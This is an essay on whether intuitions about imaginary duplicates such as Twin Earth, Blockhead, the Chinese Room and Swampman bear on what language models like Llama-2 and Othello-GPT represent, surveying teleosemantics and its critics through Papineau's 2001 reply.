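# Do Intuitions About Imaginary Duplicates Tell Us What Language Models Represent?

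## Imagined duplicates and theories of meaning, 1973 to 1987

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers who look inside these programs often report that some internal state represents a thing in the world, such as the location of a city or the position on a game board. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what makes such claims true, at first for people and animals and lately for machines. Much of the argument relies on imagined duplicates, which are creatures or machines that match a real one in some respects and differ in others. A philosopher describes the duplicate, readers feel inclined to say that it does or does not have thoughts, and the philosopher counts that reaction for or against a theory. It is far from clear that such reactions are evidence about the language models that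 companies build.

### A city inside a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran almost 40,000 place names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They saved the activations (the numbers that each layer of the model computes) for the last piece of each name. Then they fitted a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations alone. For the largest version of Llama-2, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places that were not in the probe's training data.

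The model may not represent where Paris is. If it stores only which country each place belongs to, a probe could learn the average coordinates of each country and produce a respectable map that isn't in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. Errors more than doubled but stayed well below chance level, and the probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction, though not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned something spatial.

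In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) directly altered the internal states of two smaller models to test whether the models use the location information they contain. Shifting the state for a city's name closer to the city's true location made the models better at predicting which country the city is in, and shifting it away made them worse.

Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, is a cleaner case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that the model's makers never gave it the rules or showed it the board. Probes can still recover the current board from its activations, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that editing this internal board affects the model's behaviour. According to later work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons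 in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

Even if all that is true, it is still unclear what the state represents. The statistics of text mirror geography to some degree, since people tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that a model may be exploiting a match between its internal states and the statistics of words. The match with the world would then be a by-product. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) strengthens this worry. It proves, for simple models of word meaning, that regularities in text produce map-like geometry, and finds the same shapes in large language models.

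The state might be about Paris or about the word "Paris", and both answers fit the probe readings and the edits. Choosing between them takes a theory of what makes a state about one thing and not another. Philosophers were building such theories and testing them on imaginary creatures long before Llama-2 was released.

### Representation, content and error

A representation, as these philosophers use the word, is an internal state of a system that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is what it is about, or what must be true for it to be accurate. Engineers often use the word more loosely. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that in machine learning nearly anything between a network's input and its output counts as a representation. The claim about cities is true in that sense, but not very informative.

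A theory of mental content must explain how a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's brain state is aimed at the paper on this occasion, but its content is cat, so the state is mistaken. On the simplest possible theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Paper caused this state, so its content would include paper as well as cats, and the state would not be mistaken. The same reasoning would rule out every other error. If the map inside Llama-2 represents locations, there must likewise be some sense in which it can put a city in the wrong place.

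Theories that do better divide over whether the past matters. According to some of them, content depends only on how a system is built and what it does now. Williams describes a standard example, the place cells in a rat's brain. Cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong links with one another, so the pattern of links preserves the pattern of places. In several models of route-planning, the rat uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal. But a match can also arise by chance. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain could happen to mirror the distances among asteroids in a far galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Defenders of these theories therefore add that the system must use the match, in a way that explains why it succeeds at something.

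In Yetman's version, an internal state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards z (behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances), and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H measures how surprising a variable is on average. R carries information about z when knowing z makes R less surprising. Yetman argues that some of what language models do, including Othello-GPT's play, depends on representations in this sense, but leaves open whether these represent text or the world. None of the four conditions mentions the past, so a copy assembled this morning and put in the same surroundings would meet them as well as the original.

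Other theorists hold that content depends at least partly on how a system came to be as it is. Williams gives a reason for even supporters of the structural approach to take this view seriously. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to continue a text as people would. The model's present workings fit both descriptions, so Williams looks to its training for the answer. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, reinforces the likely next word whether or not it is true, whereas later tuning on human preferences selects answers partly for what they mean. There is still no settled view. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists information, function, structural correspondence and use as rival candidates for what fixes content,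 without choosing among them.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics is the best-known family of history-based theories. It holds that the content of a state depends on a function, defined as the effect that explains why past selection kept a thing. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection kept them because they pump, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors call it diseased. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published theories of this family in 1984, used this difference between what a thing is for and what it does to explain how a state can misrepresent something.

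Frogs supply the usual illustration. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Millikan's account of what the frog's visual state represents goes like this:

1. A producer, the frog's visual system, goes into a certain state when something small, dark and moving crosses the retina.
2. A consumer, the prey-catching system, responds to that state by launching the tongue.
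3. The consumer has a selected function. In ancestral frogs this system got food into the frog, and that is why later frogs have it.
4. The function has a condition of success. The strike fed an ancestor only when there was food where the tongue landed. That condition is the content of the state: roughly, "frog food there".

A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though its eyes, brain and tongue are working exactly as they do when it catches a fly. Fred Dretske, another founder of the approach, held that selection by conditioning, as well as by evolution, can produce functions, and Williams, following Nicholas Shea, extends the idea to the training of language models.

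Critics have objected to the fourth step. A frog doesn't benefit from infected food, or from food with a crow beside it, so perhaps the content should be "uninfected food, no crow about", which seems implausible for a frog. In 1992 Paul Pietroski made a related objection using an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy it, and they climb a hill every morning to see red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the new state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and no kimu ever represents anything as red. Pietroski found that implausible, but Millikan accepted the result and kept the theory.

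Pietroski's reaction is an example of an intuition, a judgement about a described case that a person makes without deriving it from a theory. An intuition can test a theory only if it has some independence from theory. That independence also makes it hard to say what an intuition is evidence of, especially when the case is very different from anything that has ever happened.

### Same person, different water

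The classic cases are a little like experiments, because each keeps some things the same and changes something else. Twin Earth keeps the inside of a person the same and changes the surroundings. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) used it to challenge a pair of assumptions that philosophers had long held together: that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to.

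Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquid consisted of, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, and both call the liquid "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word nevertheless applies to H2O and his double's to XYZ. An English speaker of 1750 might well have called XYZ "water", but later chemists would have treated that as a mistake about the liquid, not as an older meaning of the word. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", because the two Oscars are in the same psychological state but mean different things.

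Human bodies are mostly water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact copy of Oscar. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms because he relied on other English speakers who can tell the trees apart. On a planet where the two words are swapped, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam would mean beeches by "elm".

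Many philosophers accepted the verdict, and defenders of teleosemantics generally agree that two physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts are about. If the intuition is sound, something outside the head helps to fix content. But Twin Earth does not show whether this is the liquid around Oscar now or the liquid around him when he learned the word, since for each Oscar the two are the same.

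### Same behaviour, different insides

Other cases keep behaviour the same and change what produces it. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argued against a refined version of Alan Turing's test, on which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types at it. English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined a large team listing all the ones in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would have said, and recording them on tape for a machine to search. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the visitor answers, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with those three lines.

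Block's imagined machine can keep up a conversation for an hour on any subject. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to its programmers. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead.

Block claimed only that a certain kind of inner process cannot yield intelligence. He accepted that other machines could be intelligent, as could Martians whose minds work differently from human ones. He also considered the objection that human brains might turn out to work by look-up too, and was not sure what he would say. He thought the word "intelligence" might refer to whatever goes on in people, in which case he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent. This is a large concession, because it makes the verdict on an imaginary machine depend on a factual belief about how real people work. A similar factual question now arises about language models,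 and Yetman's paper is largely an attempt to refute the view that they are look-up tables with some randomness added.

John Searle had published the more famous case a year earlier. In his Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese receives written questions in Chinese from people outside. He follows a rule book in English to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle judged that the man understands no Chinese and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. This claim goes much further than Block's. The rule book could encode a program that keeps an internal map or game board, so Searle's objection does not depend on the processing being crude. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and any understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and would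 still understand no Chinese.

Both cases concern intelligence or understanding and only indirectly the content of a particular state. Putnam addressed content more directly in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a trail that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw anyone, and Putnam concluded that the trail does not depict him. Most readers readily agree. The trail does resemble Churchill, but only by luck, and the ant does nothing with the resemblance.

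### Swampman

Donald Davidson's case, like that of the ant, depends on coincidence, but on a far larger scale. He presented it in a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in March 1986 and published the text the next year as "Knowing One's Own Mind", later reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in what sounds like English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. Swampman has the same internal structure, behaviour and surroundings as Davidson had, but lacks his history. Davidson did not claim the idea was original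 and credited Stephen Stich with a very similar example.

Davidson did not see how Swampman, his imagined replica, could "be said to mean anything by the sounds it makes", or have any thoughts. It cannot recognise his friends, he wrote, because it never met them, and it cannot remember his house. It cannot mean what he means by "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning. Later critics of history-based theories often treat it as obvious that Swampman does have thoughts.

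Davidson qualified this in a footnote, explaining that he was not claiming that a thing created by accident or artifice could never think. Swampman "simply needs time", and once he has had enough dealings with things in the world, people could sensibly describe him as remembering them or talking about them. Davidson did not say how much time. His theory and Millikan's both deny Swampman any thoughts on his first day, but for different reasons. For Davidson, Swampman has had no past contact with houses and friends, while in teleosemantics, no past selection explains why he has the states he has.

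Davidson argued, without relying on the Swampman story, that thought and language need a foundation in direct historical connections with things. If only sightings of the moon cause a speaker to hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and without such connections nobody could find out what anyone else means. "No science fiction or thought experiments are required", he wrote of this argument. A critic can fairly reply that Swampman, too, would say "There's the moon" when and only when he saw it, so an interpreter who met him would have just as much evidence of what he meant. The argument from interpretation therefore seems to support the importance of present dispositions at least as well as the importance of the past.

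Davidson's comparison with sunburn is more helpful. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but a burn only counts as sunburn if the sun caused it. If the sun burned one patch of skin and a lamp burned another, only the first would be sunburnt, even if the two matched in every detail. Davidson used the comparison to argue that thoughts can be states inside the head even though people identify them partly by their causes outside it. It also explains how Swampman could match Davidson atom for atom and still lack his thoughts, provided that having a thought depends on its causes in the same way. The comparison won't persuade someone who thinks that having a thought, like having a temperature, depends only on one's present physical state.

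### The argument from Swampman

Davidson's critics, and Millikan's, turned the story into a counterexample. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Swampman has states with content from his first moment. He believes, for instance, that his house is nearby. (This premise rests on intuition.)
2. Swampman has no history of learning, selection or training.
3. So a state can have content without such a history.
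4. So any theory on which content requires such a history is false.

Premise 2 is true by stipulation, and the remaining steps follow from the first two. Davidson accepted premise 2 and rejected step 4, so he had to reject premise 1, and a defender of teleosemantics can do the same. Millikan and others would add that Swampman does not belong to any kind that a theory of content has to cover. The argument is equally valid for a language model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one.

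The argument therefore depends on premise 1, which is hard to support independently. Swampman's conversation is not enough, since Blockhead converses equally well. Swampman's inner workings are a better reason, because they match Davidson's, and on Yetman's conditions they would probably suffice. But anyone who defends premise 1 this way has assumed a theory on which the past does not matter, which is the point in dispute. The premise has independent force only if people find it compelling before they choose a theory, and not everyone does. *Swampman*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports that some people think the answers to questions about Swampman are obviously yes and others think they are obviously no, and that William Lycan wanted philosophers to stop mentioning Swampman for this reason.

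## The naturalist objection: concepts made for actual systems, 1984 to 1996

Ruth Millikan described a case similar to Swampman three years before Davidson published his story. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, she imagined a cosmic accident in which drifting molecules come together as an exact physical double of the reader. She wrote that the double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Many people find this incredible, so anyone who agrees with Millikan needs to explain why that reaction does not count against her view.

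Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports the explanation that Millikan gave in 1984 and David Papineau gave in 1996. A theory of representation, on their view, does not try to spell out what people already mean by a word. It answers to empirical facts, and if it clashes with an intuition about an imaginary creature, the intuition is the more likely culprit. Several philosophers developed this thought in a 1996 issue of the journal *Mind and Language*. They were naturalists, meaning that they wanted a theory of the mind to fit with the natural sciences. Their objection is often treated as a single argument, but it contains three claims with different consequences:

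- Representation is a real kind, and Swampman resembles its members only by accident. If so, the intuition that he has beliefs is false.
- The folk concept of belief took shape around the cases people met, and nothing about it settles a case that nobody could meet. If so, the intuition is empty, because there is no fact for it to get right or wrong.
- A good theory may overrule a stray intuition. If so, the intuition may be perfectly respectable evidence, but other evidence outweighs it.

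It is hard to accept all of these claims at once. If there is no fact about whether Swampman has beliefs, then Millikan, who said he has none, and her critics, who said he has many, were equally wrong.

### Frogs, Valiants and people

Millikan's argument about kinds begins with a puzzle about species. Biologists generally classify animals by descent, so an animal exactly like a dog but not born of dogs would not be a dog. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull concluded that a species is a single scattered historical object whose parts need not be alike, and Hull went on to deny that human nature exists. Humans don't form a natural kind on Putnam's account either, because it requires members of a kind to share an inner structure, as samples of gold do, and nearly every human gene comes in more than one version. It seems to follow that there can be no science of human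 psychology, because there is no class of things for it to generalise about.

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, calls that result "plain wrong" and blames too narrow an idea of what a kind is. She proposes "real kinds" instead. A group is a real kind if people can learn about most of its members by studying a few, and if there is a good reason why this works. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Gold is a real kind because of its inner structure. Millikan even counts 1969 Plymouth Valiants, a model of car. She says the essence of a real kind is whatever explains why its members are alike, which can be a shared past.

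Applied to Swampman, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Belief, desire and thought are real kinds, which psychology uses to draw conclusions about some people from observations of others.
2. What makes their members alike is a history of copying and selection.
3. Swampman's states have no place in that history and resemble human beliefs only by coincidence.
4. So Swampman's states are not beliefs.

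Millikan accepts that Swampman has a lot in common with Davidson. She says the two form a real kind of their own because they have the same inner constitution. By examining Swampman, a scientist could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano. Davidson also belongs to a real kind with all other humans, but for a different reason, which is that they share a lineage. It doesn't follow that Swampman belongs to a kind with the rest of humanity, any more than two people with a mutual friend must know each other.

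Millikan accepts that people could predict a good deal about Swampman from what they know of humans, but she thinks such predictions work by logic alone. Humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, so his replica probably has one too. This follows only because the philosopher who made up the story stipulated that Swampman matches a human. Nothing in nature connects the traits of humans with the traits of things that lightning makes in swamps. She adds that a class of possible swamp people would have no natural boundary, because changing one molecule at a time leads from any of them to an elephant, a computer or the Eiffel Tower.

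Millikan's argument applies to more than Swampman's beliefs. She says he is neither tall nor short, because those words compare a creature with its biological group and he has none. His organs work neither well nor badly. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Since nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, he thinks "neither truly nor falsely", and therefore does not think.

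The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is very close to what teleosemantics sets out to prove. The camera-like eyes of octopuses and humans evolved separately, yet researchers study both as eyes, so shared ancestry cannot be what unites them. Millikan could say that selection for seeing unites them. But the likeness is also partly due to optics, because only certain arrangements of tissue will focus an image, and Swampman's eyes have one of those arrangements. If laws about present structure can explain why eyes are alike, the same might be true of representations. An opponent can therefore accept everything Millikan says about real kinds and still deny that a shared past is what unites representations.

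Some philosophers go further and hold that science should classify things by their causal powers, which would put Davidson's kidney and Swampman's in the same category. Neander, in her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that this rule would also exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis from the category of kidneys, and that biology can hardly do without historical categories such as offspring. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban historical categories altogether, but it does not show that representation is a historical category.

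A more cautious version of the argument avoids premise 2. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (Richmond 2025), drawing partly on Nicholas Shea's later restatement, presents it as a point about the burden of proof. Anyone who offers Swampman as a counterexample has to show that he really has representations. It isn't enough that scientists would explain his behaviour by attributing representations to him, because they also model traffic as a fluid, and traffic isn't one. This version concludes only that the intuition is unsupported, which is less than Millikan wanted but easier to defend. Richmond accepts it and looks for a different use for Swampman.

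### Which conditions are normal?

Millikan also argues that the past matters without relying on her view of kinds. Suppose Swampman's thoughts get their content from his present dispositions, so that one of his states is about rabbits because he would go into that state if a rabbit hopped by. A disposition concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, so this proposal needs a rule about which circumstances count.

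Millikan tries several rules for which situations determine what Swampman is thinking about, and finds trouble with each. Swampman would react to a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland, or an illusion at a magicians' convention, as he would to a real rabbit. If those situations count, his thought is not about rabbits in particular. If only things that actually exist count, what he is thinking of depends on whether his friends have lookalikes in Australia. If he comes out of the swamp short-sighted, perhaps the test should allow him glasses, but then it is hard to say why it should not also allow a telescope or an electron microscope.

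The natural answer is that only normal conditions count. Millikan argues that these can't be the conditions normal for humans in general, because a person looking through a telescope still meets them, standing on the ground and breathing air in daylight. The relevant conditions are those for using a particular concept, and they vary from person to person. Millikan learned growing up to tell beeches from elms at some distance, but Putnam never did. For Davidson, one might at least look at the circumstances in which he acquired the concept, but Swampman has no such history because he never acquired any concepts.

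I find no easy answer to this on behalf of theories that leave out the past.

 

Yetman's condition that behaviour towards a thing must survive small changes in the circumstances, for example, needs an account of which changes count as small. But Millikan concedes that she is mostly shifting the burden of proof. A state can also have content even if that content is indefinite. Frogs have the evolutionary history that Swampman lacks, and philosophers still argue over whether a frog's visual state is about food, flies or small dark moving things. If a frog can have a representation despite this uncertainty, perhaps Swampman can too.

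### The swamp-cow

Karen Neander's paper in the 1996 issue, "Swampman Meets Swampcow", applies the question to a cow instead of a philosopher. In her example, lightning in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of a cow. It grazes and moos, and a farmer who found it in a field would notice nothing odd.

An imaginary duplicate of a cow is not a cow by biologists' usual standards, because no cow gave birth to it. Millikan reports Neander's view that philosophers should not meddle with the biologists' definition of a species, which clearly excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens* too. Millikan agrees about the definition but wants more than deference to biologists, because someone could always ask why their choice of words matters. Her account of real kinds is an attempt to answer that question.

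The swamp-cow's heart pumps blood as well as any other, but pumping is not its function under the selection-based definition that Neander defended in 1991. The swamp-cow has no ancestors in which selection could have favoured a heart.

Lalor shows how strange this is by imagining a man who has a heart attack at the same moment that an exact replica of him appears, clutching its chest. On the theory, something is wrong with the man but not with the replica, because nothing makes it the case that the replica's heart ought to be pumping. Fred Dretske accepted the same result for machines. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a molecular duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge does not respond to the fuel in its tank. Dretske said that people would be mistaken to call the gauge broken, since nobody designed it to do anything.

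Christopher Boorse had used a similar case in 1976 to argue the opposite. He imagined a population of rabbits that comes into existence by accident, and he thought that their parts would obviously have functions. Neander replied that people think so because nothing in nature as intricately organised as a rabbit's eye arises without selection, so they get used to inferring function from appearance. This habit serves them well except in invented cases where the usual connection fails. Lalor similarly argues that the rule that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck is sound only because of how the world happens to work.

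This plausibly explains where the intuition comes from. It weakens the intuition but does not refute it, because a habit formed on ordinary cases can still give the right answer in an unusual one.

It is also unclear how much the swamp-cow tells us about belief. The replica is not a cow, but it does digest grass, because digestion is a bodily process that does not depend on ancestry. Neander's argument works only if having a belief is more like being a cow than like digesting. She seems to have accepted the full consequences, since Lalor reports her view that Swampman could at best "replica-learn" and acquire "replica-beliefs". Davidson thought that Swampman needed only time to acquire real beliefs. Lalor, who is broadly sympathetic to teleosemantics, thinks he would need very little, arguing that if Swampman waves at a fly and keeps waving because the fly is still there, the state that controls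 his hand is already about the fly.

Beliefs, unlike fuel gauges, are also connected with consciousness. Many philosophers think that whether a creature is conscious at a given moment depends only on its physical state at that moment. If they are right, Swampman can have a sensation of red as soon as he exists. It will then presumably seem to him that he is seeing something red, and that looks very much like a state with content. Neander acknowledges in her encyclopedia entry that a defender of teleosemantics has to deny that Swampman is conscious, as Dretske did, or say that he can have the sensation without anything seeming to him to be the case, or say that how things seem to him is neither true nor false in the usual sense. None of these options is easy to accept, and the swamp-cow example doesn't make any of them easier.

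### Going round the squirrel

The claim that the intuition is empty has a different starting point, which Millikan describes clearly in order to resist it. She borrows a story from the psychologist and philosopher William James, whose companions on a camping trip argued about a squirrel clinging to a tree. As the campers walked round the trunk to get a better look, the squirrel kept moving so that its belly always faced them. They disagreed about whether they had gone round it. They had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. Usually, anyone who does one also does the other, so nobody had needed to decide which of the two "going round" means.

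Millikan suggests that the concept of thought may be similar. A man who thinks of his wife normally has an evolutionary history, past dealings with her, a brain wired in a certain way, and a disposition to react to her when she appears. Swampman has the wiring and arguably the disposition, but not the evolutionary history or the past dealings. If people never separated these features when they used the word "thought", their past use may not settle whether the word applies to him.

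This argument assumes that the features always went together in the cases from which people learned the concept, and that nothing else, such as the concept's purpose or the nature of the things it picks out, determines which of them the concept depends on. If both assumptions are true, then "Swampman has beliefs" is neither true nor false, and the argument from Swampman fails at its first premise. But this doesn't help teleosemantics, because the theory implies that "Swampman has no beliefs" is true, and that sentence would also be neither true nor false.

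Daniel Dennett makes the objection most impatiently. His 1996 article, "Cow-sharks, Magnets, and Swampman", takes its title from examples he had already used elsewhere. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) asks what a biologist would say if a cow gave birth to something that was atom for atom a shark. He thinks the kindest response would be to treat the question as a laboured joke. He also asks whether water would be ice if a demon made it solid at room temperature by smiling at it, and thinks the question does not deserve an answer.

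Dennett's more important example is magnets, which attract iron and also have a certain internal alignment. A philosopher might ask physicists which property makes something a magnet, by having them imagine an object that attracts iron without the alignment, or one that has the alignment but does not attract iron. Dennett replies that physicists who found either object would have far more important things to worry about than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the two properties going together. They would revise the theory, and whether the word "magnet" still applied to the object would depend on how the revision turned out. Similarly, he says, if he ever met something that plausibly had beliefs but broke the regularities his own theory relies on, his theory would fail, and that would concern him far more than what to call the creature.

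Dennett and Millikan both dismiss the intuition about Swampman, but they could not easily agree on why. Dennett sees no reason why a theory of belief must hold in every logically possible world, however remote from the laws of nature, unless belief has an essence that such worlds could reveal. He does not believe in essences of that sort, whereas Millikan thinks that real kinds do have essences and that a shared history can be one. His account of minds also starts with how well people can predict behaviour by attributing beliefs.

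Dennett treats Block's conversation machine similarly. He imagines Oscar Wilde lying awake every night composing witty replies to anything anyone might say to him, then recalling them at parties. Wilde's reputation might suffer, but the wit would still be his. In the real world, a store of clever answers can only come from an intelligent agent who did the work earlier. Dennett thinks an intuition that ignores this work is a reaction to a case with the important part removed.

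The argument's weak point is its inference that a concept doesn't cover cases people have never met. Europeans had never seen a black swan before they reached Australia, yet the word "swan" applied to the birds they found there. A new case leaves the question open only if it also separates features that used to go together and nothing favors one feature over another. Even then, many philosophers think there can be an answer. Putnam held that in 1750 "water" already excluded the liquid on Twin Earth, though no one could then have told it from water. Anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict can't also say that concepts have no determinate application to cases beyond everyone's experience. Dennett avoids this inconsistency because he is equally unimpressed by Twin Earth.

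It is also not entirely certain that a Swampman is impossible. Millikan ends her paper with what she calls "comic relief" on the question. She reports that biologists say large molecules such as haemoglobin will not form when their parts merely collide, because cells have to build them in a long sequence of steps. Physicists say that any process can in principle run backwards, so a body that decomposed in a swamp could recompose there. But a Swampman made this way would also run backwards. He would have immediate memories of what he was about to do, and fresh hamburgers would emerge from his digestive system.

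### When a theory may overrule an intuition

According to Lalor, Papineau's "Doubtful Intuitions" (1996) argues that if a theory of representation is empirical, does well on the cases it was designed to explain, and has no rival that does equally well while also respecting the intuition, the reasonable course is to keep the theory and give up the intuition. This position needs fewer philosophical commitments than Millikan's or Dennett's, since it does not require an account of kinds and allows that there may be a fact about Swampman. Papineau went further in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), arguing that the case is "not even the start of an objection".

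Science has often overruled what people found obvious, and Millikan gives unconscious thought as an example. In the nineteenth century, some people found the idea of a thought without awareness contradictory. Others pointed to inner states that had many of the typical effects of thoughts even though the person was not aware of them, and the objection came to seem like a quibble about a word. Millikan says that if something is enough like thought in every other way that matters, we can call it thought.

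The example is awkward for Millikan's own side, because the people who lost that argument had refused to call anything a thought that lacked a feature thoughts had always had. Teleosemantics makes history a requirement in the same way. By Millikan's rule, Swampman should count as thinking unless history matters, and she spends most of her paper trying to show that it does. Intuitions about what counts as thought can therefore be overruled for being too strict as well as too generous, so the history of psychology offers no general presumption against Swampman.

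On this claim, whether we can dismiss the intuition depends on how good the theory is. Teleosemantics does explain how a representation can be wrong, which is a considerable achievement, but Swampman is not the only problem for it. Others are Pietroski's kimu, who climb towards red things without ever representing red, and the dispute over what frogs see. Neander writes in her encyclopedia entry that the most serious objection is that it is unclear how the theory could explain thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow, though she points out that rival theories have similar trouble. Still, teleosemantics is not well enough supported to justify dismissing an intuition merely because the two conflict. The claim is the most modest of the three and probably the safest, but it makes the decision about the intuition depend on philosophical work that was unfinished in 1996 and is still unfinished.

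### Antony's doctor

Louise Antony defended Swampman in the same issue, in "Equal Rights for Swamp-persons". Her reply describes a replica who staggers into a hospital with the symptoms of a heart attack. The doctor finds a clot in an artery and gives a drug to dissolve it, as she would for anyone else, and she would be right to expect the drug to work.

The example is most effective against the claim that Swampman resembles people only by accident. Although he has a heart like theirs by accident, it is no accident that the drug then works on him, because it acts on the chemistry of the clot, whatever the patient's ancestry. What the doctor learned about clots from human patients applies to Swampman reliably and for a good reason. By Millikan's own definition, that looks like at least the beginning of a real kind that includes both Swampman and humans.

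Millikan can reply, as in her discussion of the salivation reflex, that the doctor's expectations hold only because the story stipulates that the patient is a replica of a human being. But even a doctor who hasn't heard the story can take his blood pressure and scan his chest, and each discovery supports further predictions. Millikan is right that no science could predict what lightning will make in a swamp, but an existing science could still apply to what it has made.

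A defender of history can reply better by granting that physiology covers Swampman but denying that physiology includes any notion of health. In Lalor's heart-attack case, the replica has a clot that the drug will dissolve, but without a history nothing about him counts as a malfunction. The doctor thinks of herself as curing him only because he looks so much like the people she usually cures. One could respond that the patient is begging her to save his life, which gives her a reason to treat him whether or not his heart has a selected function. But this assumes that he wants to live, and wanting is one of the states Millikan says he lacks.

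Antony's example of the doctor is weaker against Dennett. The doctor's behaviour shows how people would probably extend their concepts if they met a swamp patient, and they might have good practical reasons for doing so. But that decision need not show that their concepts had already settled the question, just as James's campers could have agreed on a meaning for "going round" without discovering one. Against Papineau, the example gives the intuition some support because it connects a reaction to a strange story with a practice that works, but it doesn't change the case for teleosemantics.

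The treatment doesn't depend on what the patient's thoughts are about, so a psychologist would be a better example here than a doctor. She could correctly predict that Swampman will walk to Davidson's house and try the door, using the same generalisations about belief and desire that she uses for everyone else. Millikan would still ask whether Swampman really has the beliefs the psychologist attributes to him, or whether attributing them is only a convenient way to predict him, as when engineers treat traffic as a fluid.

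## Only actual cases count: Papineau's argument of 2001

Other philosophers had mostly asked whether Swampman has beliefs, but in their 1997 article "The Teleological Theory of Content", David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson asked the more practical question of whether anyone would care about the history he lacks. Their objection, together with a student's question about eating swamp people, led Papineau to give up his earlier defence of teleosemantics. In 1996 he had argued that we may reject a stray intuition if it conflicts with a good theory. By 2001 he thought the intuition about Swampman had never conflicted with teleosemantics.

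### What kind of claim is it?

Teleosemantics is not plausibly a definition of "belief", since people who have never heard of natural selection use the word perfectly well. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggested reading it as a scientific reduction, like the claim that water is H2O. As Papineau sets it out, that reduction has three stages:

1. Everyday use of the word "water" supplies a role: water is the odourless, tasteless, colourless liquid that people can drink.
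2. The word refers to the realiser, which is whatever scientifically interesting liquid plays that role.
3. Chemists discover that the realiser is H2O.

Teleosemantics would work the same way. In everyday talk, we pick out the belief that it is raining by its role, which is roughly that rain tends to cause it and that it makes people reach for umbrellas. The theory then adds the discovery that the state playing this role has the selected function of being present when it rains. Papineau agreed with all of this, and he later complained that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson forgot it in their criticism.

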